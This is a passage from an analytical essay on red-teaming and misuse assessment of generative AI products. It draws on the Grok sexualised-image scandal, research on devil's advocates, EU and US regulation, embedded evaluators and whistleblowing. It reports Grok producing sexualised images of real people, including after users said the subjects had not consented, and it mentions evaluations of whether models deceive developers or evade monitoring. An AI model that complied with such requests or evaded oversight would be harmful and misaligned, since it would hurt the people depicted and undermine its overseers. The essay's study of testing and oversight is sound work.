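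Next the team chooses its adversaries. One is a 14-year-old with a classmate's photo, no technical skill and ten minutes to spare. Another is a man who wants to humiliate a former partner and will keep trying all weekend. The team should also include someone who means no harm, such as a user who edits a news photo as a joke, only for strangers to believe it is real. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) likewise note that the "actor" behind a failure can be an ordinary user who comes across it by accident.

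The testers then try to get what each adversary wants, using photos of adult volunteers, and record every attempt, successful or not. But in Britain and many other countries, it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to check whether a product will do it. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let authorised testers make such checks. Without permission, a team can test whether the feature recognises that a photo shows a child, but it can't directly test whether the feature will create sexual images of children.

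Two people grade each result separately against written criteria, but consistent grading is difficult. When Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected nearly 39,000 attempts by paid testers to make language models misbehave, reviewers often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded.

A red team's report should give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and state what nobody tested. A manager learns more from "We got a sexual image of the volunteer in 37 of 200 attempts, with no special skill" than from "some issues with image safety", a vague phrase like those on GM's approved list.

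Finally, somebody has to decide whether to launch, preferably by a rule the company wrote before it saw the results. The rule might be that the feature can't ship if an unskilled user can get it to undress a real person in an image more than once in 1,000 attempts. If a team makes n independent attempts and never gets such an image, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it needs around 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the feature meets the rule. This estimate assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real users, who will repeat and share whatever works. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, an app that received a million such requests a day would produce about a thousand of these images daily.

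*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes a typical red-teaming workflow in which the team hypothesises the risks, designs the tests, runs them and proposes fixes. The workflow does not include deciding whether to adopt the fixes or delay the product.

### Does it help to appoint a critic?

Red teamers criticise a product because they are assigned to. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this role, the devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against a group's favoured plan.

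As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers who were working on strategic plans. Groups with built-in disagreement made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members accepted the decisions less readily. A product team that is similarly reluctant to accept a finding may do the minimum about it and then forget it.

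An assigned critic also seems to be a weak substitute for a real one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first advocate held the assigned view and that the second didn't, but didn't know what the third believed. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. Even groups whose advocate held the assigned view did worse, so the problem may be the assignment itself, perhaps because listeners can discount what a person says in a role.

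In an earlier study by the same research group, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. A red team that had this effect would leave the company more confident but no better informed. *How to Make the Best Decisions*, published by Spirituality & Health in 2018, describes organisations that want to "clone the stimulating effects of dissent" without the conflict and dislike that come with it, but Nemeth's results suggest that they can't fully do so.

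Schwenk's finding is compatible with Nemeth's, since he asked whether a devil's advocate is better than no critic and Nemeth and colleagues asked whether one is as good as a sincere critic. The answers seem to be yes and no. But it would be wrong to conclude that more disagreement is always better. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment in which teams decided better when their members had disagreed before the discussion, yet their own meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse. (Failing teams may simply have more to argue about.)

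A red team has an advantage over the advocates in these experiments because it can produce evidence. If a tester gets the app to generate a nude image of a volunteer, the image exists whether or not the tester was sincere. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the later discussion of how much the image matters and whether to delay the launch. For that discussion, a company might do better to invite someone who already objects to the feature, such as a person who works with victims of image abuse, than to ask an engineer to play the role.

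### "Let the blue team win"

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing any serious problem means rebuilding part of the software and missing a deadline.

One interviewee said that on the fifth day of testing the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win to avoid trouble later. Another had tested weather software and got it to produce invented disaster warnings. Managers at first thought these might make good publicity on social media. But when the red team showed that it could interfere with the system itself and that the defenders couldn't fix the fault, the managers angrily ordered the team to stop. At a company whose app lets customers try on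 clothes virtually, the running joke was that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

Other teams looked only for what a regulator might punish. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an online retailer said regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it would "aim to be the second least" compliant. In this view, the safest company makes its product worse for customers and gains nothing. If regulators pursue only the worst offender, each company has to do better than just one other, and standards can fall at all of them.

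Red teamers also tended to be junior. In one government project, six of them faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team had only four members, all part-time interns. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. One interviewee thought that insiders who knew how the developers had trained a model would be less creative, because that knowledge would shape where they looked for faults.

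The seventeen interviewees are too few to represent an industry. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and five were university researchers. The researchers found some of them through other interviewees. The interviews also included better examples, such as a company that arranged for a human counsellor to see test users of its therapy chatbot who were in distress. Still, the pressure to launch resembles what ethics workers elsewhere told Ali and colleagues, so it is probably not unique to China.

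Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and doing research with users, including malicious ones. Earlier testing would make fixes cheaper. But the boss who wanted the blue team to win would presumably want it to win the earlier tests too, so someone outside the product team also needs authority over the result.

### What the scope leaves out

In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues compared several red-teaming exercises by AI companies and surveyed the research. They found little agreement on what red teaming was for, what it should test, who should do it or what should follow from the results. They concluded that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model whether its own engineers had spent an afternoon on it or outside specialists had spent months.

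Majumdar and colleagues complain that most red-teaming exercises test only the model and neglect the product and the people around it. A model may behave identically in a private app and on a public website, but the harm differs greatly if strangers can see the result. They propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the project needs AI at all, how adversaries might exploit the system, and what the company "absolutely cannot allow it to do".

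Those are good questions, and they take little effort to ask before anyone has written any code. The full proposal is less convincing. It stretches the term "red teaming" to cover almost any careful thinking about an AI system, and the paper offers no evidence that companies that follow it find more misuse. Majumdar and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a company has to track, rank and fix the findings, then check the fixes, and that without this the exercise is merely performative.

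Microsoft's red team reached some of the same conclusions from experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, and warn against treating red teaming as a standard safety test with a score. Standard tests measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that automation helps a team test more widely, but that people still have to judge what counts as harm in a particular language or culture. Several of the testers in China also distrusted automated tools, which one of them called "not accurate". Language models have improved much since those interviews, so the complaint about accuracy may be out of date, but even a more accurate tool would test only what somebody told it to.

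### The misuse developers expected and the misuse they found

Some developers have published comparisons of the misuse they expected with what users went on to do. In March 2022 OpenAI described its experience with GPT-3, an early language model, in *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse*. It had prepared for political disinformation, and limited how much text the model could write at once because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A trial then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI also found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently than disinformation in its risk assessments. It said that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated the amount of others.

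Like the flood-plain residents, OpenAI was guarding against a repeat of the last famous case, in which people wrote propaganda by hand.

Large developers now publish regular reports on misuse they have detected. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them, and that North Korean workers had used it to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A few of the break-ins succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. OpenAI's reports for 2025 describe many scams and propaganda campaigns, and the company observed that most offenders were adding AI to methods they already used.

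| Developer | Where it had concentrated its precautions | Misuse it or others later found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by 2022 | Political disinformation and malicious code | Spam for medical products, racist role play |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Strictest safeguards for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Extortion, job fraud, spying |
| xAI, 2025 | A tiny team for major harms such as cyberweapons | Sexualised images of real people |

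This table suggests that the most alarming harms can take up a safety team's attention while fraudsters and bullies cause more common ones. It would be unfair, though, to treats its entries as a list of wrong guesses. A developer that guards against biological weapons hopes never to have a case to report, and if none occurs, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one. Anthropic had also tested its models' hacking abilities before these incidents.

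The reports cover only misuse that the developer detected and chose to publish. Developers whose models anyone can download see little of what people do with them. A high count may mean more misuse or better detection, as it did for drug errors on the hospital wards Edmondson studied.

A refusal may not prevent misuse either. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. A red team would have scored the refusal as a success, and it was one for the product, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the campaign against Takaichi.

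### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Grok had its own account on X, and anyone could mention it under somebody else's photo and ask for a change. It would then post the altered picture in public. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X for anybody with an account. Late that month, users began asking Grok to undress people in photos.

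For months before the surge, safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. A person who worked on Grok's image generator said that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of the year, and safety staff at X struggled even to work out whom to contact at xAI.

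*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report by Gold, cites a source who said that at a meeting shortly before the surge, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. Around the same time, three people who worked on safety and on the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. Musk had also promoted "user active seconds", a new measure of success that counts how long people spend with the chatbot. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, rewarding staff for increasing that time, whether with a bonus or a boss's praise, gives them no reason to look for victims.

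Most of this comes from former employees and unnamed sources who spoke after the scandal broke, but some of the evidence is older. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok complying with requests to undress women in images received more than 27 million views. xAI's acceptable use policy also prohibited pornographic likenesses of real people and the sexualisation of children, so somebody at the company had anticipated both, but xAI failed to act. A red team could have produced a firmer estimate than the 90% figure, but users had already shown xAI the problem in public.

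#### How many images

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexual. The *New York Times* ran 525,000 of them through AI models, had people check a selection, and estimated that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million images, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group that Musk had sued in 2023, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period to be sexualised, which implies about three million in total. Its count included men and children as well as women.

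The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,000. Even if it classified every picture correctly, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group didn't look at users' requests, so its totals mix altered photos of real people with invented ones. The group also counted swimwear and underwear as sexual. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which could be true even if the estimate is right, since a sexualised picture needn't show a naked child.

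By either estimate, the number is far larger than anything a hobbyist forum had produced. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual images of real people, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. People had to seek out that site, whereas on X the picture could appear in public under the victim's own post.

#### The response

An xAI employee wrote on 1 January that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Two days later Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the blame on people who misused Grok and changed nothing in the product. Musk later suggested that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes produce unexpected results, but most of these users had asked Grok for the content directly.

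On 8 January (9 January according to Engadget), X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it also meant that the company was charging for the feature. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also said, in a statement quoted by DW, that it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the limits on the account didn't at first extend to Grok's separate app and website, and the *Post* could still make such pictures in the American app after xAI had promised to restrict it.

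Effective precautions were available earlier. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a developer can scan a photo for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. He said this would slow responses, require more computing and block some harmless requests. Meanwhile, daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, according to figures in the *Post*. Only some of the people who downloaded it can have wanted to use it to undress people in images, but xAI lost little by acting slowly.

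After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found sexualised deepfakes on the platform in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept sexualising pictures of people even when users told it the subjects hadn't consented. A red team can test for this behaviour in an afternoon, and it needs to repeat the test after every fix.

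#### Three risk reports without Grok

Very large platforms in the European Union must assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three reports X had produced assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. The European Commission was still investigating in December 2026.

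Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. The investigation covers whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, and whether it updated that assessment before making significant changes to its service. Adding a tool that lets any user publicly alter any stranger's photo would seem to be such a change. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duties.

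One of the three European reports did discuss child abuse images, and rated their spread on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle calls the gap between that rating and what happened on the platform striking. The rating may have been more defensible for images already known to be illegal, which X typically caught by matching them against a database. A red team asked to test only that filter in December 2025 could have found that it worked, while Grok was making new images that weren't in any database.

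## Outside checks: legal duties, auditors and protected reporting

X left Grok out of three yearly risk reports, and outsiders could see the omission because European law required X to write and publish them. Most companies publish nothing comparable about misuse, so nobody outside can tell what they have missed.

### What a duty to look changes

In the earlier example, a maker that bears 5% of the harm loses $0.39 million on average by paying for a misuse study, so it skips the study. If the law requires the study, the maker has to compare that loss with the fine for skipping it and the chance of being caught. With a fine of $1 million, it will still skip the study unless it expects regulators to catch it at least 39% of the time. With a fine of $60 million, which is 6% of $1 billion in annual sales, a chance of about one in 150 of being caught is enough to make it do the study.

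This maker will choose to close the dangerous route once it finds it, but a maker that bears less than 4% of the harm will leave the route open unless the law also requires it to act.

A legal duty to analyse misuse doesn't determine how thorough the maker's analysis is. The maker could still hold a $10,000 premortem and present the results well. An independent assessor has less reason to accept that, since the assessor earns nothing from an early launch. But even a good assessor may not know where to look, and the person who does know may be an employee whose manager has told them to drop it. Legal protection for people who report concerns gives that employee another way to raise the problem.

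### The European duties

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to estimate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also take measures against those risks and update the analysis with what they learn after the sale. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them by 16 months for most high-risk systems. Most makers will also certify their own compliance, without an independent assessor.

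Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also search for other systemic risks and write scenarios showing how each could come about. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar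 to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to study misuse. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their services contribute to illegal content and to harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children. The assessment must cover deliberate manipulation of the service. Platforms must also do an assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, which seems to include a tool for altering strangers' photos. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at their own expense. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual sales.

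### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of such developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

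These laws cover a small part of misuse. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That includes help with biological weapons, but probably not millions of sexualised pictures of real women or a chatbot that helps fraudsters target pensioners individually. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The laws may work better through publicity, because journalists and a developer's own staff can hold it to the promises in its published framework.

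### What the first platform reports and audits found

The largest platforms published their first risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. A coalition of European civil society groups reviewed the assessments in March 2025 and found that they concentrated on what users posted, included too little about how the platforms' own design added to the danger, and gave few figures to show that precautions worked. The groups campaign for stricter regulation, so they were likely to be critical, but readers can easily check whether figures are missing. New Mexico's evidence about Meta's recommendations to groomers shows how informative such figures can be.

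Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. Several platforms got a negative overall opinion, but a single failed obligation is enough to produce one. The law leaves words such as "reasonable" and "effective" largely undefined, and auditors often used benchmarks the platforms had supplied. Such an audit can establish that a platform followed its own procedure for assessing misuse, but not that the procedure would detect misuse.

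Critics call this box-ticking, and the Chinese retailer that aimed to be second least compliant suggests that some companies will do no more than the rules demand. The best reply is that a regulator can check a company's risk assessment against the product itself. In July 2025 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission had bought goods there as an ordinary customer would, and concluded that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys. Test purchases like these are cheap for a regulator, and a company can't prepare for them by improving its paperwork.

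The auditors' pay is harder to defend. Under Article 37 the platform chooses and pays its auditor, although the auditor can't have sold it certain other services in the previous year. Unusually good evidence on this comes from a different field. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when their true emissions were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution.

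The same arrangement would probably help with platform audits too, but less, because their findings are harder to check. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions a second time, while two honest auditors may disagree about whether a platform looked hard enough for stalkers. Randomly chosen auditors would still not risk losing a client by reporting problems.

### Assessors inside AI companies

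Outsiders who test an AI model usually receive it shortly before release. Apollo Research, which does such testing, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research would benefit from deeper access, but a case from that summer supports its argument. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. An outsider who tested only the finished model could not have discovered that the company had left a filter off elsewhere.

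On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls within those categories.

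OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access isn't comparable to that. The terms of three of the arrangements differ as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
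|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 11 weeks for the first report | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine their controls | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| What may stay out of the public report | Information in the agreed categories | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nothing else confirms | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
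| What the assessor may disclose about the gaps | Whether its findings depended on removed material | How the gaps limit its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another term of Apollo Research's agreement, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is valuable, but an unfavourable finding will often also contain confidential information. Transluce will give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see the parts the public can't.

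Critics have focused on whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo Research's team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff who aren't on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messaging system. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The criticism seems right in light of the GM case, where an engineer's chart of crashes lay unused for years. An outside assessor who could speak only to approved staff might never have heard of it.

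The first results from Anthropic show how much a company can withhold even without a veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

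Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI. This avoids the problem in Gujarat but not every kind of dependence. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR isn't, because it is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic has compared the assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

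Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different doubt, that it is too early to speak of auditing when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This is less true of misuse, because a tester can at least count how often a model helps with a forbidden request.

But most of the new assessors examine whether models deceive their developers or evade monitoring, rather than how a fraudster or a jealous husband might misuse the finished product. The clearest recent example of an outside check on misuse is an ordinary pre-release test, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received OpenAI's new model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening, which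 previous models had usually declined. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the flaw was limited to the second layer of protection. OpenAI fixed it by supplying a version that refused every one of these requests, and released the model on 17 November.

### Have published frameworks become more specific?

If the new laws work as intended, companies' frameworks should contain firmer promises. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The study dates from just before SB 53 came into force, so repeating it would show whether the frameworks have improved since.

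Revising a framework can remove detail as well as add it. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities that its framework tracks, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules instead. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that a published threshold can be loose enough for two informed readers to apply it differently. An auditor can test a commitment such as "we will pause if the model helps an untrained person complete these five steps", but not one such as "we will respond to significant risk".

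### Strangers who find the misuse first

Some companies offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report problems. Matthew Finifter and colleagues (2013) studied the bounty programmes for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers over about three years. Each programme accounted for roughly a quarter of the security flaws that the browser's makers fixed, and cost about as much as one full-time security engineer. A bounty also makes the large number of outsiders an advantage, as it was with the Reddit commenters, who were not paid.

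Most bounties, however, pay for faults in a system's security. OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", but a man can track his wife with a tracking tag that has none of these. Some bounties do cover misuse. In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story returned to the news, Facebook began to pay people who reported apps that sold or passed on users' data. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first selected tester who could get past its safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt. Both companies had already decided which misuse they were worried about, so neither offer was much help in finding kinds they had not imagined.

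People who test a company's product without its permission run a legal risk. The main American law against hacking forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and companies have used it to threaten researchers. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith, but companies can still sue. The policy also defines such research as a search for security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will help a stalker. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models responsibly. This promise would be a small burden, so a company that says it welcomes scrutiny has little reason to refuse.

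X, by contrast, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group published research on hate speech on the platform. A US federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X had brought it to punish the group for its criticism. The group later produced one of the two main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced, which it might not have done if the lawsuit had succeeded. European law goes further and gives qualified researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing that right.

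### Employees who go over a manager's head

Employees can see ignored internal warnings that are hidden from outsiders. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the stock market regulator (7%). In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

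Whistleblower laws suit fraud better than misuse because fraud is illegal. Most of these laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, and a company that ignores stalkers' use of its trackers may not have broken any. SB 53 partly fills this gap for AI by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what has happened to it. Monthly updates would have been useful at GM, where a question could stay on an agenda for two years.

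The law's main protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. It does not cover a support agent who takes a call from a frightened woman, because the agent does not do that work and the harm the caller describes is not a critical safety incident. In the EU, general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the employee still needs a breach to report.

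Contracts can deter employees from speaking out even when the law allows it. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it. By January 2026 its policy on raising concerns was the most comprehensive among the leading AI developers, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI campaigns for companies to publish such policies and had advised OpenAI on the earlier version, so it isn't an entirely neutral judge. Whether the policy works will also depend on whether employees who use it keep their jobs.

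### Microsoft after 2002

Microsoft's security programme is the best-known case of a large company that made itself look for weaknesses in its own products. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through its server software, and important customers began to consider alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff that security should come before new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and reviewed old code. From 2004 nearly every product had to go through a fixed process that included threat modelling and a final review by a central security team. This team was separate from the product group and had to approve the product before release.

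Microsoft later published these counts of publicly known security flaws.

| Product before | Flaws | Product after | Flaws | Period after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | 119 | Windows Vista | 66 | 1 year |
| SQL Server 2000 | 34 | SQL Server 2005 | 3 | 3 years |

Known flaws fell by 45% in Windows and 91% in the database. These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than Microsoft's advertising implied. The company chose the products and did the counting, and there was no comparison group to show how much other software improved over the same years. Windows XP came out just after the worms, when many people were hunting for flaws in Microsoft's products, and a count of known flaws depends on how many people are looking. A product chosen at its worst moment will also tend to look better afterwards whatever the company does. Still, the database's drop is so large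 that these explanations probably can't account for all of it.

The figures also concern flaws that let an attacker break in, so they aren't evidence that threat modelling finds misuse of a product that works as designed. Nobody has a comparable count for that kind of misuse. Microsoft's experience does suggest that a company can review its products on this scale if it has to. Its customers pushed for the review because a worm had hurt them directly. The woman with a tag in her car isn't a customer, so in her case the pressure would have to come from the law.

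### The cost to small firms

A two-month halt that Microsoft could afford would bankrupt many start-ups. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and half as many new ones appeared. Some of the lost apps were presumably of little value, and a privacy law is different from a duty to study misuse. But the result makes it hard to dismiss the worry that compliance costs keep small competitors out.

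Lawmakers have mostly responded with size thresholds, such as 45 million users or $500 million in revenue. These exempt small firms, and in the earlier model a study is also more worthwhile when a product has more users. But size is a poor guide to some dangers. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose software designed the toxic molecules, was a small company, and xAI had only a tiny safety team while Grok was reaching the users of a huge social network.

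A graduated duty would fit better than requiring a full study from every firm. Before launch, each firm could answer a page of questions, including who might use the product against someone else, and only firms with a worrying answer would have to pay for a full study. Answering the questions would take a small team an afternoon. The firm would keep the dated form and show it to a regulator on request, so there would be a record of any false answers.
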